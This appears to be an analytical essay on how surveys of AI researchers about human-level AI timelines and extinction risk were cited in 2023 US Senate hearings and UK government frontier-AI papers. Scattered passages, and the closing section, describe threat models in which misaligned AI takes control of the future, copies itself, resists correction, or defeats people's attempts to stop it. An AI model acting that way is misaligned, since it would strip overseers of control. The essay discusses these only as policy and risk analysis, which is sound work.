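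Amodei based his forecast on six months of work that he said Anthropic had done with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google. The company found that existing AI tools could supply some of this knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill all the gaps in two to three years. Tests of actual systems are better evidence than a general impression of progress, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules, and a straight extrapolation may be wrong even if the tests are sound. A survey of conference authors would have added little, since most machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of pathogens.

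The proposals at the hearing depended on these estimates to different degrees, and the three positions described here did not depend on expert forecasts at all. Blumenthal had decided before the witnesses spoke that the country needed a regulatory body, and he supported licensing, independent testing and limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare. He mentioned extinction, but also job losses and Congress's failure to act in time on social media. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, based his case on workers, children, consumers and national security, and mainly feared that a few corporations would gain the power of governments. Russell wanted the government to force companies to withdraw any system that copied itself, broke into other computers or helped terrorists build biological weapons.

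Bengio asked for action preferably "in the coming months", and Amodei warned that the country would have "a really bad time" without restraints by 2025 or 2026. Replacing the witnesses' dates with 2060 would considerably weaken the case for acting that soon. It would not weaken Bengio's case for safety research, because a problem that may take decades to solve is worth starting on even if the deadline is decades away.

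*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) cites Amodei's 2023 testimony, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, as background. The citation does not affect the survey's figures, but anyone who presents the hearing and the paper as two separate signs of concern should check that the point in question comes from the survey's respondents and not from the paper's introduction.

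### A survey in the sceptics' hands

In December 2023, someone who was doubtful about talk of doomsday did cite a survey in a statement to the Senate. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had organised a series of AI Insight Forums outside the ordinary committee hearings, and the one on 6 December dealt with "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bengio took part again. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) begins with the speed of progress since 2019, when the most advanced model, GPT-2, could not reliably count to ten.

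In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects to the phrase "God-like AI", which she considers a way of making people afraid of scientists. She compares the fear of superintelligence to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. But she does not dismiss the risk. She writes that some experts warn of it and others reject it, and that policymakers will have to deal with the possibility because they cannot know which group is right.

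Her first recommendation is to better understand how a catastrophe might happen, and here she cites "one 2020 survey on existential risk scenarios". Philosopher Nick Bostrom and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the original scenarios, others criticised them, and the alternatives have been mostly informal. As a result, she quotes, "it is no longer clear which AI risk scenarios experts find most plausible".

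Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran the survey in August 2020 and published a summary in June 2021 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports 75 responses from 135 people contacted, a response rate of 56%. That is more than three times the rate of the 2022 AI Impacts survey, but the population is much narrower. The people invited were researchers in AI safety and governance, many of them at organisations founded to study the dangers of AI. Their institutions included MIRI, AI Impacts itself, Russell's centre at Berkeley and Bengio's institute in Montreal.

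The "experts" in Omaar's quotation are specialists in AI risk, which she does not tell the senators. The omission is a little surprising, because critics of the AI Impacts surveys complain that too many of the respondents may be worried about extinction, and Omaar, a sceptic, used a survey whose respondents almost had to be concerned about AI to be included. Her choice is defensible for her purpose, since it makes sense to ask people who have studied the scenarios which ones are plausible. But a reader who took "experts" to mean AI researchers in general would be mistaken.

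The quoted sentence comes from the section in which Clarke and colleagues explain why they ran the survey, not from its results. They had noticed that the newer scenarios existed mainly as blog posts, without the detail of a book or the rigour of a reviewed paper, and that nobody knew any longer which ones the leading researchers believed. Omaar presents this gap in knowledge as though it remained after the survey, when the results had been public for two and a half years. Her wording is careful enough to be literally true, since she writes that the survey "points out" the problem and not that it found one, but most senators would probably not notice the difference.

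### What the 75 respondents said

The results would have been more useful to her than the introduction. Clarke and colleagues told respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide 100% probability among five scenarios and an "other scenarios" option. The median was 10% to 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios", so no explanation was a clear favourite. Respondents were also not very confident in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

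The spread of the answers suggests that the medians were similar more because respondents' strong views cancelled out than because everybody found all the scenarios about equally likely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. The mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the answers from their centre, was between 9 and 18 percentage points.

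Clarke and colleagues offer a benchmark for judging how divided the respondents were. If the respondents had formed six equal groups, each certain of a different option, the average answer for any option would be about 16.7%. One sixth of the people would be 83.3 points above that average and five sixths would be 16.7 points below it, for an average distance of about 28 points. The actual average distances are between a third and two thirds of that, so the respondents disagreed, but much less than six such groups would have.

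Part of the disagreement may also be about labels. Three of the five scenarios involve powerful AI systems with the wrong goals taking control of the future, and the median respondent gave these three a combined probability of 50%. Two people who both fear such a takeover could appear to disagree because one expects it to be sudden and the other gradual. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were not clearly distinct. Their definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" was also extremely broad. A reader pointed out that it seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe AI would have prevented if someone had built one. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so, and they advised people to treat the results with caution.

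The survey's most important limit is that it asks researchers to assume a catastrophe, so their answers contain no information about how likely one is. A researcher who sees a 1% chance of catastrophe and another who sees a 50% chance could give identical answers. Likewise, disagreement about what would cause a catastrophe doesn't show whether one is likely.

Some people think the disagreement still tells us something about the overall risk. A summary written for the Alignment Newsletter, reproduced in the comments on the survey's page, treats it as another reason not to take too seriously an earlier survey on the total probability of catastrophe. This is partly right, because someone who estimates the total by adding up the scenarios should be less confident if equally informed colleagues weigh them quite differently. But people can also have good grounds for expecting a failure without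 knowing its form. Anyone who drives a badly maintained car across a desert should expect trouble, even if three mechanics name three different parts. Whether AI is like that car is in dispute, and a survey about scenarios can't resolve it.

Omaar recommends studying the threats more closely, and Clarke and colleagues also concluded that there is a lot of value in exploring the scenarios in detail. The citation is the main evidence she gives that the threats are poorly understood, so this step in her argument would be somewhat weaker without it. The results would also have strengthened her doubts about a scientific panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. She fears that such a panel would produce a brittle consensus because there is so little research to draw on, and specialists who rate their own confidence at 2 out of 6 are good evidence of that.

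Her main proposal does not depend on the survey. She suggests an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to define AGI, develop tests for it and plan for what to do if anyone builds it. Knowing that AGI has arrived would be useful whichever scenario is most plausible, but it would not show which one is about to happen. The institute would therefore leave the problem raised by the quotation largely unsolved.

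Omaar and Bengio both told senators that experts disagree, but Bengio concluded that governments should restrict dangerous systems, while Omaar wanted them to learn more first. Both can be right that experts disagree, because they mean different disagreements. Bengio's is about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which Piper compares to experts arguing about whether a plane will land. In the survey that Omaar cites, experts assumed that a catastrophe would happen and disagreed about how.

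### One scientist's 10 to 20%

Since then, a figure for the risk of extinction has reportedly also come up in the Senate. Machine-written summaries of a 2026 exchange attribute an estimate of 10 to 20% to Hinton and place the exchange at a hearing of the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Such summaries can misquote people or mistake an informal meeting for a hearing, so they do not establish who said what or in what setting. The printed record of the July 2023 hearing is far better evidence. The figure is still useful for comparing an individual estimate with a survey result.

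Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% is two to four times the 5% median from the 2023 AI Impacts question on future AI advances, but it is close to the 16.2% mean. A senator could therefore truthfully call it either alarming or typical. The survey question also counts disempowerment, so if Hinton means extinction alone, his estimate is more pessimistic than the same answer on the survey.

The range is also easy to misread. In a survey report, a range of 10% to 20% shows how much people's answers differ, but one person who says "10 to 20%" is describing his own uncertainty, or perhaps just declining to be precise. If a speaker shortens the sentence to "experts put the risk at 10 to 20%", the audience will imagine a group of people whose answers lie in that interval. The survey answers run from 0% to very high figures, and only some of them fall between 10% and 20%.

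A speaker who quotes an individual usually chooses that person knowing their view. Supporters of stricter rules can quote Hinton, and opponents can quote an equally qualified scientist who puts the risk near zero. A survey team decides whom to invite before anyone has replied, so although some people may decline to take part, nobody has selected the respondents for their conclusions. A speaker who quotes a survey can still choose which statistic to cite, but has only a handful to choose from, while one who quotes an individual can find almost any number between 0% and 100%.

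An individual estimate has some merits. Hinton can explain what he means by extinction, say what would change his mind and revise his number the next day. A senator can ask an expert which policies would lower the risk, as Blumenthal did with Bengio, and the answer may be more useful than any percentage. The witness needs survey evidence only if he or the senator claims that the rest of the field agrees.

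## The UK government's 2023 discussion paper on frontier AI

The UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper about the most capable general-purpose AI systems, in October 2023, a week before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to its disclaimer, the paper is not government policy and does not represent the views of the eight outside experts who commented on it. One of the eight was Bengio, who had testified to the US Senate three months earlier.

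The PDF edition of the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) states its conclusion in its subtitle, "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk". In the introduction, the government acknowledges that the paper concentrates on evidence for risks and that some experts consider some of them overstated. The paper covers false information, job losses, bias, cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but it calls a loss of trust in AI the overarching risk, because this would permanently deny people the benefits.

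The discussion paper makes little use of surveys of AI researchers. Page 15 of the PDF has one sentence on surveys about when human-level AI might arrive and another on researchers who disagree. The government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, contains no survey figures and emphasises intelligence assessments.

### "Greater than 10%" by 2035

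The UK government writes that the "median respondent" in some surveys of published machine-learning researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a "greater than 10% chance" of arriving by 2035. It adds that the surveys "have been critiqued". The surveys, listed in footnote 100, are the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys and the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues.

The first row of the table below comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and the others come from *Forecasting AI Progress*, in which Zhang and colleagues also re-analysed the 2016 answers with their own method.

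| Answers | 10% chance | 50% chance | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, original analysis | 2025 | 2061 | More than 10% |
| 2016, re-analysed | 2032 | 2058 | 14.1% |
| 2019, new respondents | 2034 | 2060 | 10.8% |
| 2019, people who had also answered in 2016 | 2042 | 2076 | 4.2% |

AI Impacts reported a 50% chance by 2060 for its 2022 survey. Its averaged curve reached 10% nine years after the 2016 survey and four years after the 2023 survey, so the 2022 curve almost certainly also reached 10% before 2035.

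The government's sentence therefore holds for the main sample in all three surveys, though only just for 2019. The exception is the group of 49 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 and had become more cautious by the second survey. Zhang and colleagues could not show that this shift was more than chance, so the government had a good reason to leave it out. The choice of 2035 may come from a table in *Forecasting AI Progress* that lists probabilities at five-year intervals. For 2030, the table gives 7.1% for the 2016 sample and 5% for the 2019 sample, and 2035 is the first year listed in which both exceed 10%.

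The phrase "median respondent" is less accurate. AI Impacts averages all the respondents' curves, so its dates aren't any one person's forecast. Zhang and colleagues describe each person's curve with two numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale, and take the median of each separately, so the resulting curve may not match anybody's forecast.

True medians are available for the 49 people who answered twice. In 2016, the 27 who were asked for a year gave a median of 2033, 17 years away, for a 10% chance. The 22 who were asked for a probability gave a median of exactly 10% for 2036, 20 years away. Both results are very close to the government's claim, but they come from few people.

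The claim would have been badly wrong if the government had used the question about occupations. In 2016, the median answer for when the chance of full automation of labour would reach 10% was 50 years, or 2066. Even the averaged curve, which produces earlier dates, did not reach 10% until 2036.

The surveys also defined human-level machines differently. AI Impacts asked about machines that outdo human workers at every task. Zhang and colleagues set a lower standard for their new respondents, asking about machines that can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The government is discussing autonomous agents that do most economically valuable tasks better than human experts, and it does not tell readers that these definitions differ. Where the figure comes from AI Impacts, the mismatch probably makes the government's sentence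 too cautious, because machines that do everything better should take longer to build than agents that do most things better.

### One curve, two impressions

People usually quote these surveys for the date by which researchers saw an even chance of human-level machines, around 2060. When the government published the paper, 2035 was 12 years away and 2060 was 37. A minister who hears 2035 will probably think of the next two or three parliaments, while one who hears 2060 may leave the problem to a successor. Both dates come from the same forecasts, in which researchers in 2019 also saw an 89% chance that human-level machines would not exist by 2035.

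A low probability threshold makes sense in a paper about risk, just as it makes sense to build flood defences when the chance of a flood is below 50%. If it takes ten or fifteen years to learn how to control very capable machines, the earliest plausible date matters more to a government than the median date.

However, the 10% date is less reliable than the 50% date. The 2016 answers give either 2025 or 2032 for a 10% chance, depending on how one combines them, but 2061 or 2058 for a 50% chance. The 10% date varies more because a few people who expect an early arrival pull up the average. In the group of 22, the average probability in 2016 for ten years ahead was 9%, but the median was 2%. For 20 years ahead, the average was 21% and the median 10%. Someone who wants an alarming early date can therefore get one by averaging.

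The government chose a year that also fits the more cautious method. Even so, adding the seven words "and an even chance by about 2060" would have shown readers that the typical respondent did not expect human-level machines soon.

### Footnote 100, figure by figure

The UK government's discussion paper names its three surveys and gives a sample size and response rate for each, though most of the figures need some correction. This is still better than the White House, which did not describe who had answered the survey it cited in 2016.

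| Survey | Respondents in the footnote | Respondents according to the survey team | Response rate in the footnote | Response rate according to the survey team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 406 | 352 | 20% | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | 524, including 296 with usable forecasts | 20% | 20%, counting all 524 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 734 | 738 | 17% | 17% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 21% of the 1,634 people contacted. Zhang and colleagues confirm the number, since they later wrote to "all 352 respondents". The footnote's figure of 406 probably comes from a check for bias in the 2016 paper, which compares "respondents (n=406)" with 399 people who did not reply.

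Grace and her co-authors do not explain why this check covers 54 more people than their main count. Perhaps they included people who answered only part of the questionnaire. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives an even higher number, 472, in an analysis of people who had completed some part of the 2016 survey. In any case, 406 does not match the footnote's response rate, because 406 out of 1,634 is 25%.

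The 2019 figures have a similar problem. The 20% response rate is based on all 524 responses, but Zhang and colleagues then excluded 214 people who had skipped the forecasting questions, 12 whose probabilities fell over time when they should have risen, and two who had typed unintelligible text. This left 296, or 11% of the people contacted. A footnote could correctly give either 524 responses and 20% or 296 and 11%, but pairing 296 with 20% is an error.

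The gap of four in the 2022 figure is harder to explain. It could be a typing error or a slightly different count, but it makes no practical difference in a survey sent to more than 4,000 people.

The government says critics have faulted the 2022 survey, partly for its low response rate of 17%. The main text extends this criticism to all three surveys. Neither version is quite fair. A rate of 17% is hardly worse than 20%, and a reader who sees the two rates side by side may conclude that the older surveys are sound and the newest is not. All three have the same weakness, since about four in five of the people invited did not answer.

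The footnote's remarks on bias are mostly good. The government writes that researchers on the two older surveys checked for response bias and found none that was significant, but that unmeasured variables may still have caused some. This last warning is in the 2016 paper, and it matters most because no demographic check can reveal whether worried people were more likely to reply.

"No significant bias" slightly understates the differences between respondents and non-respondents. In 2016, respondents had an average of 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for non-respondents. In 2019, 33% of respondents were working on a doctorate, compared with 20% of non-respondents. These differences are statistically significant and fit Margaret Mitchell's suspicion that senior people tend to ignore such invitations. They probably did not affect the forecast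 dates much, because neither citations nor seniority predicted a respondent's forecast in 2016.

Where respondents had studied made a much larger difference. In 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a 50% chance of human-level machines within 30 years, while those with degrees from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. The government mentions neither this gap nor the effect of the question's format, which Zhang and colleagues found again in 2019.

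The discussion paper also separates the survey from evidence about how well AI researchers predict. Five pages earlier in the PDF, the government writes that progress has greatly surpassed expert predictions in many domains and fallen short in others, and cites an analysis that scored the forecasts from the 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives examples of both. The 2016 respondents saw an even chance that AI would master the full set of Atari games by late 2033, and DeepMind announced in March 2020 that its AI had done so. But their forecasts also implied that about four of the survey's milestones would be met by the start of 2022, and only two were, a shortfall small enough to be due to chance. A reader who saw this information next to the 2035 figure would know to treat the figure as a rough guess that could be wrong in either direction.

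The government updated the web edition in April 2025, but the footnote still gives 406. It also omits the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose results had been public for more than a year by then and whose averaged curve reached 10% in 2027.

### What the "other researchers" believe

The UK government then presents the opposing view, that "many, if not most, other researchers" do not expect AI systems to match human performance generally within twenty years, and do not agree that it is a concern. Footnote 102 supports these two separate claims with the NLP Community Metasurvey and an article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*.

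The Metasurvey is a poor source for the first claim. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a survey of opinions on controversial issues, including industry influence, ethics and concerns about AGI. The findings the paper highlights concern researchers' views on the importance of AGI, whether language models understand language, and how useful benchmarks are. None forecasts when AGI will arrive. The question about a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war has a time limit, "this century", but that limit applies to the catastrophe and cannot show what anyone expects within twenty years.

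The Metasurvey is more relevant to the second claim but only partly supports it. Michael and colleagues report that respondents were "split almost exactly in half" on the importance of AGI, which justifies "many" but not "most". Importance is also different from concern, since someone can consider AGI important for its benefits, or dismiss it as a research topic while fearing what a company might do with it.

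The answers on catastrophe are more favourable to the government. Only 36% of respondents found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, though a person can be concerned about AI without expecting anything that bad.

The government does not mention that 327 people responded to the Metasurvey, about 5% of its target population. It had just warned readers about the 17% response rate of a survey suggesting that human-level AI may come fairly soon, and it should have applied the same test to a survey it cites for the other side.

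In the Metasurvey, Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how their colleagues would answer, and found that researchers misjudged their own field. For example, respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling up models could solve real-world problems. Since specialists can misjudge one another's opinions, officials who write "many, if not most" need a survey that asked the question directly.

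Marcus's article does not show how many researchers agree with him that AGI is not imminent. His argument is evidence about AGI itself, and perhaps good evidence, but it is one person's view. It is also compatible with AGI arriving in fifteen years.

### Better evidence two footnotes earlier

The claim about twenty years is still probably true, and the surveys in footnote 100 support it. *Forecasting AI Progress*, by Zhang and colleagues, gives probabilities at five-year intervals. Interpolating between them puts the chance of human-level machines by 2043, twenty years after the discussion paper's publication, at about 23% for the 2019 sample and 27% for the 2016 sample. In the 2022 survey, the date given for a 50% chance was 2060. The typical respondent in all three surveys therefore did not expect human-level machines within twenty years.

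This makes the word "other" misleading. The same person can easily see a chance of more than 10% by 2035 and still not expect such machines by 2043, though the government appears to describe these as the views of two camps. Someone who gives 11% by 2035 and 23% by 2043 thinks early arrival is unlikely but possible, which is roughly what the composite 2019 respondent thought. Readers who take the passage as a dispute between two groups will overestimate how much researchers disagree about dates.

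The claim about concern has weaker support. In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts showed respondents an excerpt from Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 70% called the problem at least moderately important, and 11% said it was not a real problem. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, while 12% wanted less.

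The government may have been thinking of another question in the same survey. When asked how valuable it was to work on Russell's problem now, 63% of respondents said it was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8% said it was more valuable. Many researchers in 2016 thus considered the danger real but not urgent. Saying so would have been more accurate than saying that they did not see a concern, and it would have suited the paper's call for more research.

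### Loss of control without a survey

In the chapter on loss of control, the UK government writes that many experts are concerned that losing control of advanced general-purpose AI is a real possibility, and that the loss "could be permanent and catastrophic". The chapter cites no survey of AI researchers, but it does cite a survey by the consultancy Deloitte of people who use AI products, 43% of whom wrongly believed that generative AI always gives factually correct answers.

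To support the claim about experts, footnote 249 mentions the concerns of Hinton and Bengio, whom the government calls "the two most highly cited computer scientists of all time". It also quotes the one-sentence statement of May 2023 on the risk of extinction, and notes that the signatories included more than 100 AI professors and the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

This shows that many experts are worried about extinction, but it is weaker evidence about loss of control because the statement does not say how AI would cause extinction. A professor who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could sign it while expecting people to stay in control of AI. Only Hinton and Bengio address loss of control directly, and Bengio also reviewed the paper. Footnote 263 cites him again, for his July 2023 Senate testimony on bad actors who might give an AI system the goal of preserving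 itself. He is worth citing, but he counts as one expert across the citations and the review.

The government gives less evidence for the opposing view. It writes that many experts think the likelihood of losing control is very low, or that the subject distracts from present harms, but it cites only one article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna. An article by two authors doesn't show that many experts hold these views, though the claim itself is reasonable.

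The government could have cited a survey for both sides. It had already used the 2022 AI Impacts survey for its dates, and that survey also asked about loss of control. The median answer to that question was 10%, and a quarter of respondents answered 0% on the general question about outcomes. These figures would have given readers a better idea of the division than citing two famous scientists for one side and an article for the other.

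The government may still have been wise to leave these figures out. The 10% was the higher of two inconsistent medians, so quoting it responsibly would have taken several sentences of explanation, which newspapers would probably have left out. The government instead relied on names and signatures, which made its claim vaguer but harder to misquote.

### How much the call for research needs the figure

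The UK government argues in the paper's conclusion that the risks of frontier AI require further research "regardless of likelihood". Taken literally, this is too strong, because nobody should spend public money researching a danger with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. The case for research therefore needs some evidence that the chance is not negligible, and the paper's sentence about the survey helps to provide it for the most advanced systems.

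Besides the surveys, the government supports its claim that advanced agents could arrive "in the not too distant future" by pointing to several leading companies that are trying to build them and believe they may succeed this decade. It also uses forecasts based on computing costs and the growth of AI research, which sometimes give a more than 10% chance by 2035, as the surveys do. However, the companies have a commercial reason to sound confident, and the government cites a single essay by Holden Karnofsky for the forecasts. The surveys add the views of a wider group, most of whom had no AI product to sell, since 82% of respondents in 2016 and 80% in 2019 worked in academia. The claim would be somewhat weaker without the surveys.

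The recommendation for research would stand even if human-level machines never arrive. Much of the paper deals with systems that already existed in 2023, which could spread false information, reproduce bias and help criminals write convincing phishing emails. The government also argues that companies lack the incentive to make their products safe, that safety standards are immature and that nobody can reliably test what a model will do.

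Research is also a modest request, since it is inexpensive compared with the harm a catastrophe would do. It is useful to people who disagree about the danger because it may show which of them is right. Even an estimate of 3% by 2035 would have been enough to justify a research programme. A proposal to license or halt the development of advanced AI would need much firmer evidence on timing, and the choice between citing "10% by 2035" and "50% by 2060" could change a minister's mind.

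## The UK Government Office for Science paper on future AI risks

The Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers on scientific evidence, wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* as a companion to the discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. The annex followed research between April and September 2023 and recommends no policies. The discussion paper took one probability from three surveys of AI researchers, but the office gave a range of dates in the annex, after first warning readers about such surveys. It also consulted more than 50 experts.

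### The warning and its source

In paragraph 20, the office calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" because it often overestimates or underestimates technological progress and can draw on too narrow a pool of experts. In paragraph 21, the office writes that researchers have run surveys since the early 1970s, but that different questions and definitions make the surveys hard to compare, and that they can suffer from small samples, poor design and selection bias. Seven notes list six surveys, because the seventh note repeats the fifth.

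The source for the warning about samples, design and bias is a 2023 blog post by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. She was checking the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, which had spread far beyond the field. Mathias Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* names the physicist Max Tegmark, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the people who made the claim. Mitchell was not convinced by the 2022 AI Impacts survey. Her main point, as reported in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, was that only 81 of the 162 people who answered its question about losing control of AI put the probability at 10% or higher.

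The count supports the office's warning about small samples, but less strongly than it seems to. Pollsters routinely describe a whole country from a thousand interviews. If the 162 respondents had been a random sample of AI researchers, the margin of error on "half" would have been about eight percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 42% and 58%. But 83% of the people AI Impacts invited never took part, so the sample was not random and may have selection bias, which a larger sample with the same response rate would not remove. Eighty-one seems damningly few mainly because people compare it with the size of the field, which Techdirt puts in the hundreds of thousands.

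Mitchell's post is also an odd source for paragraph 21, because she was checking a claim about extinction and the paragraph concerns surveys of when AI might gain particular capabilities. More than twice as many people answered the 2022 question on the timing of human-level AI as answered the one on extinction. Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023) counts 356, including only complete answers, and AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which the project has kept updating, gives 461. The warning about small samples applies much better to some of the other surveys in the office's notes, one of which had 35 respondents.

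### Where 2040 and 2068 come from

Twelve paragraphs later, the office writes that surveys from 2011 to 2022 give "a 50% likelihood of human level AI by 2040-2068". The sentence has no footnote, but the most likely sources are the six surveys listed in paragraph 21. Five of them fall within those years, and the sixth is a 1972 poll by the AI pioneer Donald Michie.

The table lists the results and, where available, the dates for a 10% and a 90% chance. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran the 2011 poll, which received 35 answers.

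| Survey | Answers | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | – |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 356 or 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |

The early end is almost certainly the overall median from Müller and Bostrom, 2040, which the White House also quoted in 2016. Readers who check the date against AI Impacts' list may be misled about its source, because the list attributes 2040 to the 100 most cited authors in AI, whose median was 2050. AI Impacts appears to have copied the combined results for all four groups into that row.

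The late end probably comes from Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee's survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), which the office lists twice. In the summer of 2018 they approached randomly chosen people at three AI conferences in Stockholm and Prague, collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses. The median respondent saw an even chance that within 50 years, or by 2068, AI systems would collectively be able to do 99% of paid human tasks at least as well as a typical person.

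The date could also have come from an Our World in Data article, which gives 2068 as the result for respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey who estimated probabilities for fixed years, compared with 2054 for those who named years. This is less likely, because it would mean quoting half of the sample when the combined result, 2061, was better known. Our World in Data also had to read the 2068 off a chart, since the survey team had not printed the number. The paper has no footnote for the date, so nobody outside the office can be sure of its source.

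If the 2068 figure comes from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, much of the gap between the two ends of the range may be due to different definitions. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do "most human professions" as well as a typical person, which is much less than 99% of all paid tasks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked about 90% of tasks, and the median answer was 25 years, or 2043. With these closer definitions, the two surveys' estimates are about three years apart. The office combined results based on different definitions into one range, although it had warned that such differences make comparisons difficult.

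The range also depends on which surveys the office counted. In the list by AI Impacts, median dates for an even chance run from 2035 to 2074. The 2035 date comes from interviews with 37 people in 2011 and 2012, about half of whom worked on general AI. The 2074 date comes from the same 2018 survey as the office's 2068. AI Impacts used the question about a single "broadly capable" system that could do 99% of tasks, and took the date from a curve combining all the forecasts, whereas the office appears to have used the plain median. Neither date reflects answers to the AI Impacts question about occupations, which put an even chance more than a century away in both 2016 and 2022.

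### What a range of medians hides

The median answer in each survey fell within the office's range of "2040-2068", but this does not mean that most experts expect human-level AI between those years. Individual answers varied much more widely. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any year up to 5000, and the standard deviation of the answers was 153 years, more than five times the length of the office's range.

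Individual respondents were unsure too. The median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance are 53 years apart in Müller and Bostrom's survey and 74 years apart in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. The office's range covers 28 years because it combines only the surveys' medians, which leaves out most of this uncertainty.

Müller and Bostrom left out their seven "never" answers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discarded the forecasts of 15 people who gave more than 5,000 years, which they treated as "never". Counting those 15 as late forecasts would make the median somewhat later. Ministers might also want to know that 9% of the people who completed the survey had in effect answered "never".

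The office mentions "significant inter-subject variation", meaning that respondents disagreed with one another. The phrase resembles one in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports "large inter-subject variation" and gives the example of Asian and North American respondents, whose predicted dates were 44 years apart. The office left out this example, which would have shown readers that two groups within one survey can differ by more than the surveys in the office's range differ from one another.

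The annex was last updated in April 2025, but its range still includes no survey after the 2022 one. The omission matters little here, because the later AI Impacts dates of 2047 and 2042 both fall within the range.

### More than 50 experts and no questionnaire

Immediately after the survey results, the Government Office for Science reports estimates from its own experts, who dated the first AGI anywhere from 2025 to 2070 to never. Several people at the leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, and others did not think it was possible at all. In a note, the office says that the estimate "does not reflect a large survey" and that it does not claim to have a statistically representative sample.

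This disclaimer is more candid than most of the citations of real surveys, and the office also names the people it consulted. The acknowledgements list 50 people, including Hinton, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher at Oxford. Seven worked at DeepMind. Others were specialists in law, economics or eye medicine, who may give excellent advice on the effects of AI but have no special knowledge of when AGI will arrive. The office does not report what question it asked, how many people answered it or how many said "never", so readers cannot tell whether 2025 was the view of one person or ten.

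The two ranges measure different things. The first contains the middle answers of several surveys, while the second contains the most extreme answers from one group and can only widen as officials talk to more people. The surveys' range would also have ended in "never" if the office had reported their most extreme answers.

A company scientist who calls AGI "a possibility" within ten years also does not necessarily disagree with a survey that gives an even chance by 2060, because the typical respondent to that survey saw a 10% chance by 2029. The office still gives readers a good reason to be careful with the companies' view. Just before the estimates, it writes that many of the experts who claim AGI is imminent have a commercial interest in it, and that the need to attract investment is highly likely to influence what people in the industry say in public and in private.

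The office is less careful when it claims that forecasters on prediction platforms expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) "much sooner" than survey respondents do. Its footnote cites a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about the first "weakly general" AI system, which is a lower standard than AGI. According to Our World in Data, forecasters answering a separate Metaculus question in November 2022 gave an even chance of AGI by 2040. That year is at the early end of the office's range.

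### Existential risk without a number

The office defines an existential risk as one of human extinction or societal collapse. It says there is not enough evidence to rule out such a threat from future AI systems that are misaligned or inadequately controlled, but that "many experts" consider it very unlikely and see few plausible routes to it. A system would have to gain control over something like weapons or financial systems and then defeat people's attempts to stop it. The office describes three ways this might happen: a system pursues its goals harmfully and resists correction, one company's model comes to control many critical systems and fails, or people become irreversibly dependent on AI they do not understand.

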